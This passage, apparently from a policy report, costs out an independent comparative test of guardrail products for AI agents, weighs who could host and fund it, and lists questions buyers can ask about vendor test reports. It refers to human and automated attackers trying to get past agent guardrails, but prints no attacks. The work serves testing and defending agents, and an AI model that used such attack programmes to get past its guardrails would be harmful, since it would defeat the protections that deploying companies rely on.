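| Human attackers | 180 person-days | $270,000 |
| Writing attacks and tasks | 150 person-days | $225,000 |
| Total | | $607,500 |

On these assumptions, people account for about 80% of the cost. The human attackers alone cost almost 11 times as much as the 40,000 runs on one agent. Labour costs more than computing as long as the average run costs less than $2.75. An hour-long run of a coding agent could easily cost more than that, so computing might account for most of the cost of testing such agents.

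Adding an automated attacker would be fairly cheap. If it made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, as Gray Swan's did in Anthropic's coding test, testing 18 products would take 144,000 runs and cost $90,000, a third of the cost of the human attackers.

The total comes to $33,750 per product. CrowdStrike paid NSS Labs an average of $75,000 for two private tests, so the estimate is not obviously too high. It may well be too low, because it leaves out the cost of product licences, engineers to connect 18 products to three agents, disputes and legal advice.

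If the laboratory needs to save money, it should first reduce the number of times it repeats each scenario. Suppose repeated runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Running each of 200 scenarios ten times then gives about as much precision as 364 independent runs, and running each five times gives about as much as 333. Halving the repetitions would save $37,500 and lose very little precision. Either way, the laboratory could distinguish two products that stop about 90% of attacks only if their rates differed by at least four or five percentage points.

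Retests are more expensive than they look because they need new attacks. Four rounds a year with 60 new attacks each would cost about $180,000, nearly all of it for writing the attacks. Including retests, the whole programme would cost about $800,000 a year if the laboratory ran one full test annually, or about $1.4 million if it ran one every six months to replace each expired report.

### Who could host and pay for it

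AMTSO already does much of the administrative work such a test would need, since it publishes test plans and checks whether laboratories followed its rules. It reported in its July newsletter that it was also preparing to launch its own certification scheme, for the engines in services that scan files with many products.

But vendors have a lot of influence in AMTSO. Of the 15 people in the working group for the 2019 Standard, ten worked for security vendors and two for testing laboratories. AMTSO also states that the Standard is not intended to ensure accurate results. AMTSO would be a poor choice to select the attacks used in a test, though it could reasonably check procedures and arbitrate disputes.

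A consortium of buyers would have the right incentives, because its members lose money if a bad product gets a good score. If 400 companies joined, each would pay $2,000 a year for the $800,000 programme. Members whose contracts allow it could lend the laboratory ordinary customer accounts, which would make anonymous tests and surprise retests much easier. To persuade companies to join instead of waiting for the free public report, the consortium could let members choose some of the scenarios and see the results a month early.

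Insurers could afford the programme more easily than most buyers. They could also compare the scores with later insurance claims to see whether products that do well in the test prevent losses. However, an insurer that knows which guardrails work can price its policies better than its rivals, so it has a reason to keep the results private. A public funder or consortium should therefore accept an insurer's money only on the condition that the results are published.

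A public institute has no product or insurance to sell. CAISI, which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute both have experience attacking agents and helped with Gray Swan's competition. NIST also has long experience comparing commercial products. It tests face-recognition software on images that developers can't see and publishes the results by name. Those developers submit their own software, though, so NIST would need a different procedure to buy guardrails anonymously.

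In 2026 the American commitments have been to standards and research. In January, CAISI asked companies and researchers for information on how to secure agents and measure their security. In February, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has three parts:

- support for technical standards led by industry
- support for open-source protocols for agents
- research on agent security and identity

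Common standards, such as a shared format for recording blocked tool calls, could make a comparative test cheaper. But the initiative does not include a comparison of commercial guardrails, and neither institute seems to have announced one. A government may also be reluctant to publish bad results for companies it buys from or wants to promote.

The best arrangement would probably be for buyers and insurers to pay into a common fund held by a public institute. The institute would also keep the fingerprints of the sealed attacks and assign each round to a laboratory at random. This would copy the parts of the Gujarat trial that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. A second laboratory could recheck 20% of the protected runs on one agent for about $4,500 in model charges, plus staff time.

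### Questions to ask about a test report

Until such a test exists, buyers have to judge the reports that vendors show them. KuppingerCole's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from an analyst firm, notes that claims about how well guardrails work are "rarely backed by reproducible testing". A buyer can learn a lot about a report by asking the vendor these questions:

1. Who chose and paid the laboratory, and could the vendor have kept a bad result secret?
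2. Which version and settings did the laboratory test, and will our account have the same ones?
3. How often did the attacks succeed with the product switched off?
4. How many of the blocked attacks did the product stop, and how many did the model refuse?
5. Who wrote the attacks, and could the vendor have seen them or similar ones beforehand?
6. Did anyone revise the attacks after the product blocked them, and how long did they have?
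7. How many different scenarios resemble the way we use our agent?
8. How many ordinary tasks did the product block or delay?
9. When did the test end, and has anyone repeated it since?

For example, F5's online summary of its commissioned test covers only part of this list, so buyers considering the product should ask F5 for the full report and check whether it covers the rest.

A buyer with time for only two questions should ask how often the attacks worked without the product and how much ordinary work the product blocked.
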